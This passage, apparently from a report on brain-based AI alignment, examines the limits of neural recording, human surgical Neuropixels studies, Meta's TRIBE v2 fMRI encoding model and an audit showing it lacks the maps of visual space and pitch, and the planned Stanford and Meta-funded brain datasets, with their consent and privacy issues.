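If each doubling of the data adds the same amount to a model's score (log-linear scaling), a gain that takes 1.6 years with imaging would take 5.2 years with electrodes. This assumes that the amount of data depends only on how many neurons researchers record at once, but they can also record for longer or use more animals. Mineault and colleagues also note that their trend doesn't account for signal quality, which varies widely in imaging.

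Neuron counts also leave out how often each neuron is read. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) plots an information rate, the number of neurons multiplied by the effective number of readings per second, with the latter capped at 200. A microscope that films 10,000 neurons ten times a second collects 100,000 readings a second, while a set of probes that records 1,000 neurons at the full 200 collects 200,000. Electrodes are therefore less far behind in information rate than in neuron count, at least for signals that change quickly.

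Most of the recent growth in electrode recordings comes from Neuropixels probes. Nine of the ten largest recordings that Mineault and colleagues found used versions with several shanks. The 2021 version has 5,120 sites and can read 1,536 at once, four times as many as the original could. Extending a smooth trend line may therefore predict the next decade poorly, since progress could stall if this design stops improving or jump if a new one replaces it.

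### Three or four hours with each neuron

In most macaque experiments with high-density probes, researchers insert the probe into the brain, record, and remove it the same day. These acute sessions last three or four hours at most. *Condition-Dependent Noise Correlations without Condition-Dependent Spike Counts*, for example, recorded for about three hours after waiting at least 30 minutes for the tissue to settle around the probe. Waiting reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it, and a monkey will work for juice for only a limited time.

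The probe sits beside different neurons each day. This is a problem for digital twins, because each neuron's readout has to be fitted to that neuron's own responses. The best-case projection for macaque V4 is 26 hours of recording, which would take at least six full sessions with the same cells. A good core trained on pooled data might bring the requirement within a single session, as it did in mice, but somebody has to collect the data for the core first.

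The limit also restricts the choice of stimuli. TVSD's monkeys saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of grey. At that pace, 22,000 images and the repeated test set take about two hours and 45 minutes without breaks, which would fill an acute session even with a perfectly cooperative monkey. Implanted arrays let researchers spread the images over several days.

Mineault and colleagues therefore want to scale up chronic recording, in which the electrodes stay in place. Researchers have already used Neuropixels to track neurons in mice for months. This is harder in monkeys because the probes are often too fragile to last long in a primate's larger, more mobile brain. Utah arrays last longer but record from fewer, more widely spaced sites, and only near the brain's surface. So far, primate researchers have mostly had to choose between recording many neurons they can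 tell apart for a few hours and recording fewer, less distinct signals for months.

### Fourteen times more recording

Longer recordings may not help much if the added data resemble what was already recorded. Chen, Wang and Yue (2026), in *iBrain*, trained a network on recordings from electrodes inside the brain. Slightly more than half of the hours came from large electrodes, mostly in people, that pick up the summed activity of many neurons. The rest were recordings of spikes from several species. The network learned by reconstructing hidden stretches of the signal. They then trained it further on smaller, labelled datasets to decode arm movements, and measured R², the share of the variance in movement that it explained.

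Increasing the first stage of training from 500 to 7,160 hours raised R² from 0.882 to 0.914 on one benchmark and from 0.887 to 0.903 on another. The gains shrank beyond 2,000 hours. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because recordings from the same person or session repeat much of the same information, so the variety of the data grows more slowly than the number of hours. They recommend adding more subjects, tasks and types of recording.

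Redundancy is plausible, but the benchmarks may also have had little room for improvement. An R² of 0.882 leaves 0.118 of the variance unexplained, and the additional hours reduced this unexplained variance by about a quarter. Some of it is presumably noise. Labelled data from the task itself made a much bigger difference. On the second benchmark, the network reached 0.588 with a tenth of the labelled trials, compared with 0.903 with all of them.

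iBrain decodes movement, and Chen and colleagues did not compare its representations with those of another AI model. Their result therefore can't show how alignment would change with more data. But it fits with OmniMouse's modest gains from additional sessions and its designers' call for more varied stimuli. Both results are reasons to spend extra recording time on new subjects and stimuli before lengthening existing recordings.

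### From macaques to people

Macaques are more closely related to people than mice are, but it is hard to measure how similar their representations are to human ones. Leutenegger trained four copies of a small vision network, each with a different learning rule, left a fifth untrained, and used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare all five with electrode recordings from macaques and fMRI from three people.

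In V1 and V2, the correlations were 0.15 to 0.30 for macaques but 0.01 to 0.08 for people. Leutenegger attributes the difference to the cleaner signal from electrodes. That is a reasonable guess, but the monkeys saw textures and the people saw objects, so the images may also have contributed.

In IT, the ranking of the five networks in macaques did not correlate with their ranking in people. This is very weak evidence of a difference between the species, because with five networks only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would have been statistically significant, and because the two species again saw different images. In August 2026 Leutenegger also reported a software error that had distorted the results for two of the five networks, and warned against using any of the rankings for V4 and IT. Scores in early visual areas were still higher for macaques.

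A better comparison would use the same pictures for both species, as Li and colleagues (2025) did in *Triple-N Dataset*. They used Neuropixels to record from IT in five macaques, who viewed 1,000 images that people had already seen in a large fMRI study. Each image appeared four to eight times. *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence*, by Bao, Li and colleagues, adds recordings from V1, V2 and V4 in two macaques. With shared images, a difference in score can't come from the choice of pictures, but it can still come from comparing neurons with voxels. Single-neuron recordings in people are needed to separate that effect from differences between the species.

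Human recordings are also the only option for studying language, because a macaque can see a broken machine and an injured worker but can't read a report of the accident.

### Recording during brain surgery

The first human study with Neuropixels involved three patients. Massachusetts General Hospital reports that the team recorded more than 200 neurons in two of them over five to ten minutes. Older devices could record a few dozen. The third patient's recording had so little spiking that a later analysis, *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode*, left it out.

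The original probe is only a centimetre long, so surgeons could reach deep areas with it only after removing the tissue above. Brown and colleagues used a 45-millimetre version with 4,416 sites, of which 384 can record at once. They tested it in nine patients and reached the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, through intact cortex. No probe broke and no patient had complications from the recording. The recordings lasted between 5 and 21 minutes, since the team allowed itself at most half an hour of operating time for research, including setup.

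The number of neurons recorded per patient has not risen as it has in animals. Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, recorded up to 146 units in six patients in Britain. Wu, Yan, Kong and colleagues used a flexible array that moves with the brain to record up to 135 neurons at once in 11 patients. Both counts are below the 200 of the first study, although teams differ in how strictly they decide what counts as a neuron. The main improvements have been in reliability and access to deeper areas.

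In twenty minutes, at one word per second, a patient could hear 120 words ten times each. That is enough for an experiment on a few related concepts, but not for a survey of the thousands that a language model uses. In one operation in London, researchers played a patient phrases such as "parking spot" and "piggy bank" to study how neurons respond to familiar and unfamiliar combinations of words.

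Medical need also determines where the probe goes. Brown and colleagues recorded only from tissue that surgeons were about to remove or from the path of an electrode they were implanting anyway. Six of the nine patients were having epileptic tissue removed, and seven were under general anaesthesia. All nine recordings came from the non-dominant hemisphere, which usually contributes less to language. The data therefore come disproportionately from diseased or anaesthetised brains, and from areas that are less useful for studying verbal concepts.

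Electrodes that stay in place avoid some of these limits. *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (US National Institutes of Health, June 2026) describes work with eight patients who had microelectrode arrays in their brains and took part in conversations. Researchers used the activity of single neurons to predict the grammar, meaning and context of sentences. Paralysed people have also used implants for long periods to control speech software and cursors. Those implants usually sit in areas that control movement, so they too sample the brain unevenly.

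Larger surgical studies are planned. Veeva's *Measuring single neuron activity in the brain* describes a British trial that would recruit fifty patients. Recording each patient for 20 minutes would provide about 1,000 minutes of data, slightly more than the 900 minutes from eight mice that Wang and colleagues used to train their core. But at 150 neurons per patient, the recordings would cover 7,500 neurons, compared with 66,000 in the mice. The patients would also have to hear or see comparable material for a shared core to learn much from them.

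## Pooled brain scans and Meta's TRIBE v2

Brain scanning with fMRI needs no surgery, so researchers can record from healthy volunteers for hours. Laboratories have shared scans of tens of thousands of people, but most of their datasets are small and hard to combine. Meta trained TRIBE v2, an encoding model it released in March 2026, on several of these datasets at once. It predicts how the entire cortex responds to video, sound and text.

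### Why brain scans are hard to combine

In *Open-fMIND*, Barbano, Marraffini and Wassermann (2026) found 1,066 human fMRI datasets on OpenNeuro, a public archive. The median dataset has 25 people. Each laboratory chose its own scanner settings and tasks, and many shared their scans unprocessed. Barbano and colleagues processed several hundred datasets with the same software and released the results from 322 of them, covering 11,379 people. The software failed on the scans of another 2,637 people.

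The datasets still differed after identical processing. Barbano and colleagues divided each brain into 400 regions and calculated the correlation in activity between every pair of regions. A simple classifier using only these correlations identified the correct source dataset out of 268 in 60.3% of cases, compared with 0.37% by chance. A network trained on the pooled scans could therefore learn to recognize scanners and tasks instead of learning about brains.

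Brain scans also differ from person to person. Researchers used the same kind of correlations to match scans from a volunteer's later visit to those from their first. They succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 2.7% for guessing, even when all the candidates came from the same dataset. The spot that responds most to faces is in a slightly different place in each brain, so a mapping fitted to one person transfers poorly to another.

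Open-fMIND is useful for training a network to model how brain activity changes over time. A network pretrained on it predicted people's general cognitive ability about as well as one pretrained on UK Biobank, a larger collection with restricted access (correlations of 0.415 and 0.409). But the same network with random weights reached 0.380, so pretraining on either collection didn't help much on that task. Open-fMIND also lacks the pictures, sounds or words that caused the brain activity, which is a bigger problem for measuring alignment.

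An older method for combining brain scans from different people, called hyperalignment, has everyone watch the same film and uses their responses to map activity in one brain to activity in another. Most existing data can't be combined this way, because laboratories rarely use the same film.

### How TRIBE v2 works

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, get around this by using AI models to describe every stimulus in the same format:

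1. Three pretrained models process the stimulus. V-JEPA 2 receives the last four seconds of video, Wav2Vec-BERT receives the sound, and the language model Llama 3.2 receives each word along with the 1,024 words before it. Their weights stay frozen.
2. TRIBE v2 compresses the activity of each model to 384 numbers, which gives 1,152 numbers for every half-second.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines these numbers over 100 seconds. A predicted response can therefore depend on what happened earlier in a scene.
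4. A separate linear layer for each person turns the transformer's output into predicted activity at 20,484 points on the cortex and 8,802 voxels in deeper structures, once a second. The predictions allow for the roughly five seconds that blood flow takes to respond.

Brain scans of one volunteer watching a sitcom and another listening to a podcast can help train the same transformer. The digital twins of mouse visual cortex also share a core, but TRIBE v2 starts with features from AI models instead of learning them from neurons.

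A generic layer replaces the person-specific one in a tenth of the training examples, which lets TRIBE v2 predict an average response for people it has no data on. Training also hides each type of input 30% of the time, so that the model still works on a silent film or a podcast.

The eight datasets contain 1,118 hours of fMRI:

| Dataset | Use | People | Hours of fMRI | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
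| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | 4 | 269 | *Friends* and four films |
| LeBel 2023 | Training | 8 | 86 | Podcast stories |
| BOLD Moments | Training | 10 | 62 | Three-second video clips |
| Wen 2017 | Training | 3 | 35 | Silent video clips |
| The Little Prince | Testing | 112 | 180 | A spoken story |
| Human Connectome Project | Testing | 176 | 179 | Films |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Testing | 86 | 161 | Full-length films |
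| Narratives | Testing | 321 | 147 | Spoken stories |

Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) mentions more than 700 volunteers, but the main model was trained on only 25 of them, who spent a combined 452 hours in the scanner. Four of them provided about 60% of those hours. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested the model on the other 695 volunteers, who were scanned for just under an hour each on average. They chose this split because earlier work had found that long recordings of a few people make better training data, while a reliable group average needs many people.

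### How well it predicts

An earlier version of TRIBE won the Algonauts 2025 competition, in which 263 teams predicted the brain responses of the four Courtois NeuroMod volunteers to films. Its average score was 0.215, and the runner-up's was 0.210. TRIBE's scores for individual volunteers ranged from 0.172 to 0.238, a spread more than ten times the gap between the top two teams, so among the best entries the score depended less on the model than on the volunteer.

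D'Ascoli and colleagues compared TRIBE v2 with a strong linear baseline that used the same AI features and training data but replaced the transformer with a weighted sum over nine seconds of input. TRIBE v2 beat the baseline on every dataset, so the transformer captures something that a linear mapping misses. Even the linear model did better when it was trained on pooled data from several people.

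Accuracy on Courtois NeuroMod rose log-linearly with the hours of training data per person, with no plateau. That is encouraging, but each volunteer had already provided 67 hours, and four more doublings would take more than 1,000 hours per person. The curve also comes from four people watching mostly one sitcom, so it can't show how much new people or more varied material would add.

D'Ascoli and colleagues tested the model on people it hadn't been trained on, comparing its predictions with the average response of everyone in a dataset. The correlation was near 0.4 for the Human Connectome Project, whose 7-tesla scanner gave the cleanest data. The median volunteer's scan correlated half as well with the rest of the group.

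Beating the median volunteer is easier than it sounds, because a single scan contains noise and personal quirks that the model's prediction doesn't. If one scan correlates at 0.2 with the average of 175 others, noise and quirks together have about 21 times the variance of the signal that people share. Averaging 175 scans divides the variance from noise and quirks by 175, so a perfect prediction of the shared signal would correlate with the average at about 0.94, the noise ceiling. By this rough calculation, which treats the whole cortex alike, a correlation of 0.4 accounts for less than a fifth of the explainable variance in the group's response.

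TRIBE v2 can also adapt to individuals. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained it further on half of each new person's data, at most an hour, and tested it on the rest. It scored two to four times as high as a linear encoding model trained from scratch on the same person. Much of this gain comes from TRIBE v2's earlier training on other people's brain scans, since an hour is very little data for training a model from scratch. Pooling is therefore useful to the many laboratories that can scan each volunteer for only an hour.

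### Running experiments without volunteers

d'Ascoli and colleagues next repeated classic experiments inside the model and compared the results with real scans from Individual Brain Charting, a project that has put a few volunteers through dozens of standard tasks. They turned pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words into still videos lasting one second each. For each category, they took the predicted response five seconds after the picture appeared and subtracted the average response to the other categories. The predicted responses were strongest in the areas already known to prefer each category, such as the fusiform face area for faces.

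They also tested language. Complete sentences produced a more left-sided predicted response than lists of words, as they do in people. Sentences about emotional pain activated the temporo-parietal junction more than sentences about physical pain did, again matching the real scans. The original film for an experiment comparing speech with other sounds was unavailable, so they used clips from the dataset that had supplied most of the training data. That result is therefore weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar material.

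In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) tested TRIBE v2 on charts, which are further from ordinary film. An earlier fMRI study had compared how 20 people's brains responded to bubble charts and to three-dimensional surface charts. TRIBE v2 correctly predicted which type of chart would produce the stronger response in 11 of the 14 areas of cortex where the study had found a difference. Coin flips would do that well about 3% of the time if the 14 results were independent, which they probably aren't. Most of the correct predictions were in visual areas. The volunteers had been answering questions about the charts, and TRIBE v2 has no straightforward way to take a written question into account.

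Their simulation of 120 charts took about an hour on one graphics card. At that speed, alignment researchers can search for informative stimuli. Suppose two vision models predict existing scans equally well, but one relies on texture and the other on shape. A researcher could run 100,000 pictures through both models and TRIBE v2, select the few hundred on which the predictions differ most, and scan people looking at those. d'Ascoli and colleagues likewise propose using TRIBE v2 to screen experiments before scanning anyone.

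### The risk of circular comparisons

TRIBE v2's simulated responses can't fully replace brain scans for measuring how well an AI model aligns with brains, although Meta promotes it as a "digital twin of human neural activity" that lets researchers test theories without human subjects. All of TRIBE v2's information about a sentence comes from Llama 3.2 and, if someone reads the sentence aloud, Wav2Vec-BERT. If Llama encodes two sentences identically, a text-only simulation will predict identical brain responses, even if people would respond to them quite differently.

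Comparing Llama with this simulated brain would therefore partly compare Llama with itself. Other language models could also benefit, since they learn from similar text and may miss the same distinctions. Training a new model to match the simulated responses would have the same flaw, because the new model would learn largely from other AI models.

The simulation is only partly circular, because real scans determined how TRIBE v2 combines the features and which features it uses to predict each part of the cortex. That information is new and could show, for example, which of Llama's features best predict activity in a language area. But the simulation can't reveal a human distinction that all three source models lack, and those are the distinctions alignment researchers most need to find.

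### What the simulated brain leaves out

One distinction that TRIBE v2 largely misses is where an object appears in the frame. The early visual cortex is laid out like a map, so neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring patches of cortex, and things on the left activate the right side of the brain. But TRIBE v2 averages its video features over all positions in the frame to save memory, so a dog on the left gives much the same average as the same dog on the right. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledged that this discards information about position and expected it to hurt predictions in early visual areas.

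Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, measured the damage. The audit used standard laboratory stimuli, including rotating checkerboard wedges, moving dots and tones that rose and fell over five octaves. Strawa checked the analysis on an artificial model with human-like maps built in and on another with none. It found the maps only where they existed, apart from an occasional weak signal for distance from the centre of gaze. Then Strawa ran it on TRIBE v2:

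| Test | Artificial model with maps | TRIBE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference of V1 for the opposite side of the scene (effect size) | 2.73 | 0.05 |
| Match with the human map of direction from the centre of gaze (correlation) | 0.997 | −0.02 |
| Spread of preferred pitch across the auditory cortex (octaves) | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Preference of area MT+ for moving dots (effect size) | 3.95 | 4.31 |

The map of the visual field is missing, and so is the map of pitch found in the human auditory cortex. The absence of the pitch map is harder to explain, because TRIBE v2 does not average its audio features over pitch. Strawa suggests that training on speech and film sound may be responsible, but did not test this. The primary auditory cortex also has only about 45 points at the model's resolution, which makes a fine gradient hard to detect.

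The results for motion were very different. Of the 1% of points that responded most selectively to movement, 22% fell inside MT+, an area that covers 0.42% of the cortex. Oddly, the share dropped to 11% when Strawa removed the silent soundtrack from the videos, though that is still far above chance. Results for distance from the centre of gaze varied with the stimulus design, and Strawa considers them unresolved.

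Strawa concludes that simulated experiments are reasonable when they depend on what is in a stimulus, such as a face or movement, but untrustworthy when they depend on its position or pitch. The same rule should apply to alignment scores. An AI model that ignored position could look perfectly brain-like when compared with TRIBE v2's version of V1.

d'Ascoli and colleagues list other limits. Because TRIBE v2 learned from fMRI, it can't predict the millisecond timing of neurons. It has no input for touch, smell or balance, and covers neither childhood development nor illness. It also models a brain that only watches and listens, without making decisions or acting on them.

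### Whether prediction leads to understanding

TRIBE v2 is one of several foundation models of the brain, large networks trained on broad collections of brain data for many uses. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford, Neuralink and others released or began building such models that year, and that some teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that the models will keep improving with more data. In November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate on these models, in which the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault discuss whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

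People used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides, so accurate prediction doesn't require understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that a large network may leave scientists worse off than a tide table would, with both a brain and a model they don't understand. On this view, understanding means reducing a complicated phenomenon to simpler principles, which a network with millions of weights doesn't do by itself.

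A good model is much easier to study than a brain, because researchers can read every unit, remove any part and repeat an experiment as often as they like. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* says that such models partly generalize across species, brain regions and tasks, which suggests that neural activity follows common rules that a network can learn. Mineault and colleagues' plan to copy the brain's robust perception also depends on models being easier to study than brains. More recently, Mineault (2026), in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, credited advances in AI with giving neuroscientists better models for understanding the brain.

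TRIBE v2 provides some evidence for each view. When d'Ascoli and colleagues broke its final layer into five components, each resembled a network that neuroscientists already knew, such as the language network or the visual system, so the model contains some structure that people can recognize. But it also beat strong baselines while lacking the map of the visual field, one of the best-established features of the visual cortex. A high average score evidently doesn't guarantee that a model has the brain's basic organization. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (2026) similarly says that these models will transform the field only if scientists learn more about how they work internally.

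How much this matters for alignment depends on the goal. An operator who wants to find the pattern for injury inside the factory model might need only accurate predictions of how people's brains respond to reports of injuries. Copying the robustness of human vision is harder because engineers have to know which properties of the brain produce it.

The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body shapes what the brain does through limb mechanics and constant feedback from movement, and that models of the brain should include both. A person's idea of injury presumably comes partly from being hurt and pulling away from danger, whereas TRIBE v2 receives no touch input and learned from scans of people lying still. But people born unable to feel pain still learn what an injury is, so sight and language must convey much of the concept.

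## Two planned collections of human brain recordings

TRIBE v2's accuracy kept rising with more hours of data per person, up to the most available, and two projects announced in 2026 aim to supply more. Stanford University launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project in November. Meta funds the other, the Digital Brain Project, which the Rothschild Hospital Foundation in Paris coordinates. Both groups want to train a foundation model of the human brain and share their recordings.

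### Stanford's 14,000 hours

Stanford researchers hope to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford declined to say how much.

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) divides the work into ten campaigns, each on a different area of mental life. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* (2026) lists movement and decision-making among the project's other subjects. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reported that on 11 November the team was waiting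 for an ethics board's permission to recruit volunteers.

The volunteers will use a 7-tesla fMRI scanner and a wearable MEG helmet. They can't use both at once, because the scanner's magnetic field is about 700 trillion times as strong as the signals the helmet measures.

### A stronger magnet and a lighter helmet

Blood that has given up its oxygen is weakly magnetic and slightly distorts a scanner's field. Active brain tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood than it needs, which reduces the distortion, and fMRI measures that change. A stronger magnet increases both the distortion and the overall signal. Seven of the eight datasets behind TRIBE v2 came from 3-tesla scanners.

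Researchers can use the extra signal to record smaller voxels. Shrinking a voxel from 2 millimetres across to 1 cuts its volume, and roughly its signal, to an eighth. Stanford Radiology (2025) says its new 7-tesla scanner can image the brain at below a millimetre and show the layers of the cortex. In sensory areas, signals from the eyes and ears arrive mostly in the middle layers, while feedback from other parts of the cortex arrives mostly above and below them. Large voxels mix these signals together, so smaller ones could help separate the response to a picture from the brain's expectations about it, though blood flow still takes seconds to respond.

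MEG is much faster because it detects the magnetic fields of the neurons' own electric currents. These fields are around 10 femtotesla, about six billion times weaker than the Earth's. Older machines detect them with superconducting sensors that need liquid helium, and the insulation keeps the sensors a few centimetres from the brain's surface even when the head touches the helmet.

The new helmet uses optically pumped magnetometers, and the method is known as OPM-MEG. Each sensor contains a small cell of metal vapour. A laser aligns the atoms so that the vapour lets light through. A magnetic field tilts the atoms, which makes the vapour absorb more light, and a detector registers the change. The sensors don't need extreme cold, so they can sit directly on the scalp. The field from a small patch of cortex weakens with roughly the square of distance, so it is almost three times as strong at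 a sensor 3 centimetres away as at one 5 centimetres away.

Stanford University's *New scanner brings advanced whole-brain imaging to Stanford* describes a system with 144 sensors that fit different head sizes, including children's, and let the wearer move. The system still needs a 13,000-pound shielded room because it could otherwise detect a passing bus.

Stanford staff differ on how precisely the helmet locates activity. Milena Kaestner, who runs the laboratory that houses it, says it is precise to the scale of millimetres. Seda Akibiyik, who works on the project's data collection, told Chan that locating activity is difficult with this method. Akibiyik's caution seems right for complicated activity, because the cortex has thousands of possible sources and many combinations would produce the same 144 readings.

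### Can two blurred recordings make a sharp one?

The project's main scientific hypothesis, "super-resolution", is that a model made to match fMRI, MEG and behaviour together will show brain activity in finer detail than either fMRI or MEG can, and perhaps in as much detail as electrodes inside the skull.

Suppose two patches of cortex, A and B, respond to a spoken word 50 milliseconds apart. fMRI shows that both responded but not which responded first. MEG shows an early burst of activity and a late one but not which patch produced each. For a second word, fMRI shows a response only in A, and MEG shows only the early burst. Only a model in which A responds first can predict all four recordings.

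Jin and Wehbe (2025) tried this on a small scale in *Estimating Brain Activity with High Spatial and Temporal Resolution*. Five people listened to more than seven hours of stories during conventional MEG. Eight other people had already heard the same stories in an fMRI scanner. Jin and Wehbe used a transformer to estimate activity at 8,196 points on a standard cortex, 50 times a second, from features of the stories. They used the physics of magnetic fields to predict MEG from these estimates, and a model of blood flow to predict fMRI. They trained the transformer to make both predictions fit the recordings.

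Jin and Wehbe then tested the model on nine patients who had listened to a podcast with electrodes on or in their brains. With no training on these patients, its predictions correlated significantly with the recordings at 916 of 1,268 electrodes. In another test, its predictions matched the correct minute of recording better than a wrong one more often than chance at 683 electrodes. After they fitted a mapping to the patients' data, the model also predicted the recordings better than a linear encoding model trained only on those patients.

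That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the joint model had already learned from hours of other people's recordings and was a transformer, while the rival was a linear model with at most 20 minutes of training data. The podcast lasted half an hour, and the test used ten minutes of it. Jin and Wehbe didn't run the electrode test on versions of their model trained with only MEG or only fMRI, so the advantage may have little to do with combining the two. The joint model also predicted fMRI slightly worse than ordinary single-person models in all eight people, though it predicted MEG better in all five.

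Stanford could run the missing test by training one model on fMRI, one on MEG and one on both, each with the same total hours of recordings, and comparing their predictions with electrode recordings from patients who had seen and heard the same material. The university's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute already plans to compare its model with simpler baselines and to use outside datasets.

Both instruments may miss some detail. fMRI can't separate face neurons from house neurons that are thoroughly mixed within one voxel, and MEG probably can't either. Matching human behaviour as well is presumably meant to fill in what the recordings lack. In an interview with Weiler, in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, Dan Yamins, one of the project's researchers, argues that there are few ways to solve the problems brains have to solve, so a network that performs the same tasks tends to develop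 similar internal activity. If he is right, matching behaviour could supply the missing detail. But Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that systems with the same outputs can have different representations. Any detail filled in this way would then be an AI model's guess, and aligning other AI models with it would be as circular as aligning them with TRIBE v2.

### Scanning people while they play games

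The Digital Brain Project began with a $5 million call for applications in spring 2026. The call, issued under the name Rothschild Foundation Hospital, was for projects that would record each person for many hours and focus on reasoning, action and planning. Fifty-eight teams applied. In July, Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026) announced the nine winners and another $10 million for later work. Each winner will get up to $500,000. A tenth laboratory, in Paris, is taking part too.

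The teams will record brain activity with MEG or high-field MRI while people play interactive games, solve problems and make decisions. TRIBE v2 was trained only on recordings of people watching and listening. Someone watching a film of a worker on a broken ladder may recognize the danger but doesn't have to act on it. In a game, the same person might have to choose between a fast route and a safe one. Researchers can then test whether brain activity related to danger predicts the choice.

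This matters for alignment because two AI agents can both take the safe route for different reasons. One may represent the danger, while the other may only repeat a route that earned points in training and might fail as soon as the danger moved. If people's brain activity just before a choice reflects the danger, researchers could check which agent's activity resembles it more. Comparing responses to pictures of ladders wouldn't reveal this difference, since both agents might recognize a broken ladder.

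Games make the analysis harder, though. Players control what appears on the screen, so no two sessions are alike and researchers can't estimate a noise ceiling from exact repeats. Two players may also see the same screen while one is about to jump and the other is waiting. An encoding model that receives only the video would predict the same brain activity for both, so it also needs information about their goals and earlier moves. Even then, it might score well mainly by predicting the activity that accompanies button presses. The foundation's plan includes controlled tests of reasoning alongside the games, which should help separate these causes.

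Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to use 7-tesla fMRI to improve models of visual processing rather than decisions. Yamins told Weiler in 2025 that the Stanford team was targeting things that seem "easy about being human", such as understanding speech or opening a bottle, and didn't expect to model complex life decisions. Neither team has announced a task about consent or promises, and recordings of people losing a life in a video game are a poor substitute for recordings of people experiencing an injury.

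### More people, not many more hours each

Stanford's total is much larger than that of any dataset TRIBE v2 used, but most of the increase comes from recording more people. The best comparison is Courtois NeuroMod, which supplied most of TRIBE v2's training data. *CNeuroMod Data Collection Complete* (Boyle, Pinsard and Bellec, 2025) describes the finished collection.

| | Courtois data used to train TRIBE v2 | Complete Courtois collection | Stanford's plan |
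|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 6 | About 100 |
| Hours per person | 67 | About 200 | About 140 |
| Total hours | 269 | About 1,200 | About 14,000 |
| Instruments | 3-tesla fMRI | 3-tesla fMRI | 7-tesla fMRI and OPM-MEG |
| Material | A sitcom and four films | Films, stories, memory tasks, video games and more | Ten campaigns |

Stanford's 140 hours also cover two instruments, so an even split would give 70 hours of fMRI per person, almost exactly what TRIBE v2 had. The log-linear curve from d'Ascoli and colleagues shows how accuracy rises with hours per person, so it can't predict what Stanford will gain from 25 times as many people.

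The 70 hours should be more useful than TRIBE v2's 67 because 7-tesla recordings are less noisy. In the simple formula for fitting a digital twin's readout, halving the variance of the noise helps as much as doubling the number of observations. Nobody has yet shown how large the improvement would be.

With a fixed number of scanner hours, researchers have to choose between recording a few people for a long time and many people for a short time. Recording one person for many hours lets them test the same brain on many kinds of material. Boyle and colleagues recorded each of six volunteers during 29 sets of tasks, including 48 hours of video games such as *Super Mario*. A model trained on one volunteer's recordings can learn how the same patch of cortex responds to a film, a word and a decision.

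But six people are too few to show how much human brains vary. The Courtois volunteers were all right-handed and between 31 and 47 when they joined. If a fifth of the population represented some concept in an unusual way, there would be a 26% chance that none of six randomly chosen people did. With 100 people, the chance would be practically zero. The most useful representations for AI safety are those that most people share, and a model aligned with six brains might copy their quirks instead.

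Breadth looks like the better choice for new recordings because TRIBE v2 could adapt to a new person with an hour of data or less. But 100 people could still be spread too thinly across ten campaigns. If each person took part in all ten, they would spend about seven hours per campaign in each instrument, roughly as much as Jin and Wehbe's volunteers did. If each campaign instead recruited ten new people, every volunteer could give it 140 hours, but the campaigns would have no volunteers in common to link them.

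The Meta-funded project has no public target for recording hours. If each hour cost $1,000 in total, nine full grants would pay for 4,500 hours, almost four times as many as the complete Courtois collection.

### Feasibility and use

The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether Stanford's plan is feasible and scientifically useful. The schedule is demanding but not absurd. Collecting 14,000 hours in five years would take about 56 hours of recording a week, or 28 on each machine, not counting preparation and failed sessions, and other researchers use both machines too. Each volunteer would have to complete the equivalent of 70 two-hour visits, and some will drop out.

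Doubts about whether the recordings will be useful are harder to settle by waiting. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald that "you can't explain one black box with another black box". More data won't answer that objection, because a larger model may predict the brain better and still be no easier to understand.

Stanford's team also wants to predict what happens when doctors stimulate or suppress part of a brain. The campaigns announced so far only record activity, and a model that predicts ordinary activity well can still be wrong about the effects of changing that activity.

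There is also some confusion over what the result would be. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* reserves the term "digital twin" for a model of one specific person that researchers keep updating with new measurements. Yamins instead wants to capture what people's brains have in common, which is a more useful goal for alignment.

### Consent and privacy

Both projects promise open data, but on different terms. The Rothschild Hospital Foundation says it will publish the entire dataset after anonymizing it. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute promises free access for researchers worldwide but may allow only "controlled access" to some of the data. Courtois NeuroMod combines the two approaches by letting anyone download and use the recordings of four volunteers without restriction, while requiring researchers to register for access to all six.

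A brain recording can identify a person even after their name is removed, because brain activity differs enough between people that researchers can often match someone's later scans to their earlier ones. Someone who had a named scan of a volunteer, perhaps from a hospital, might therefore be able to find the same person in a public dataset. They could then learn how the volunteer performed on hundreds of memory and reasoning tasks. The data from Stanford's first campaign could also include voice recordings of volunteers describing what they saw, which are easier to recognize than brain scans.

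Consent is difficult because nobody knows what future software will be able to infer from the recordings. A volunteer who agrees to vision studies in 2027 may not anticipate that someone might use the same data in 2040 to estimate their risk of dementia. Withdrawing consent would stop new downloads but wouldn't recall existing copies or remove the data's influence from models already trained on it.

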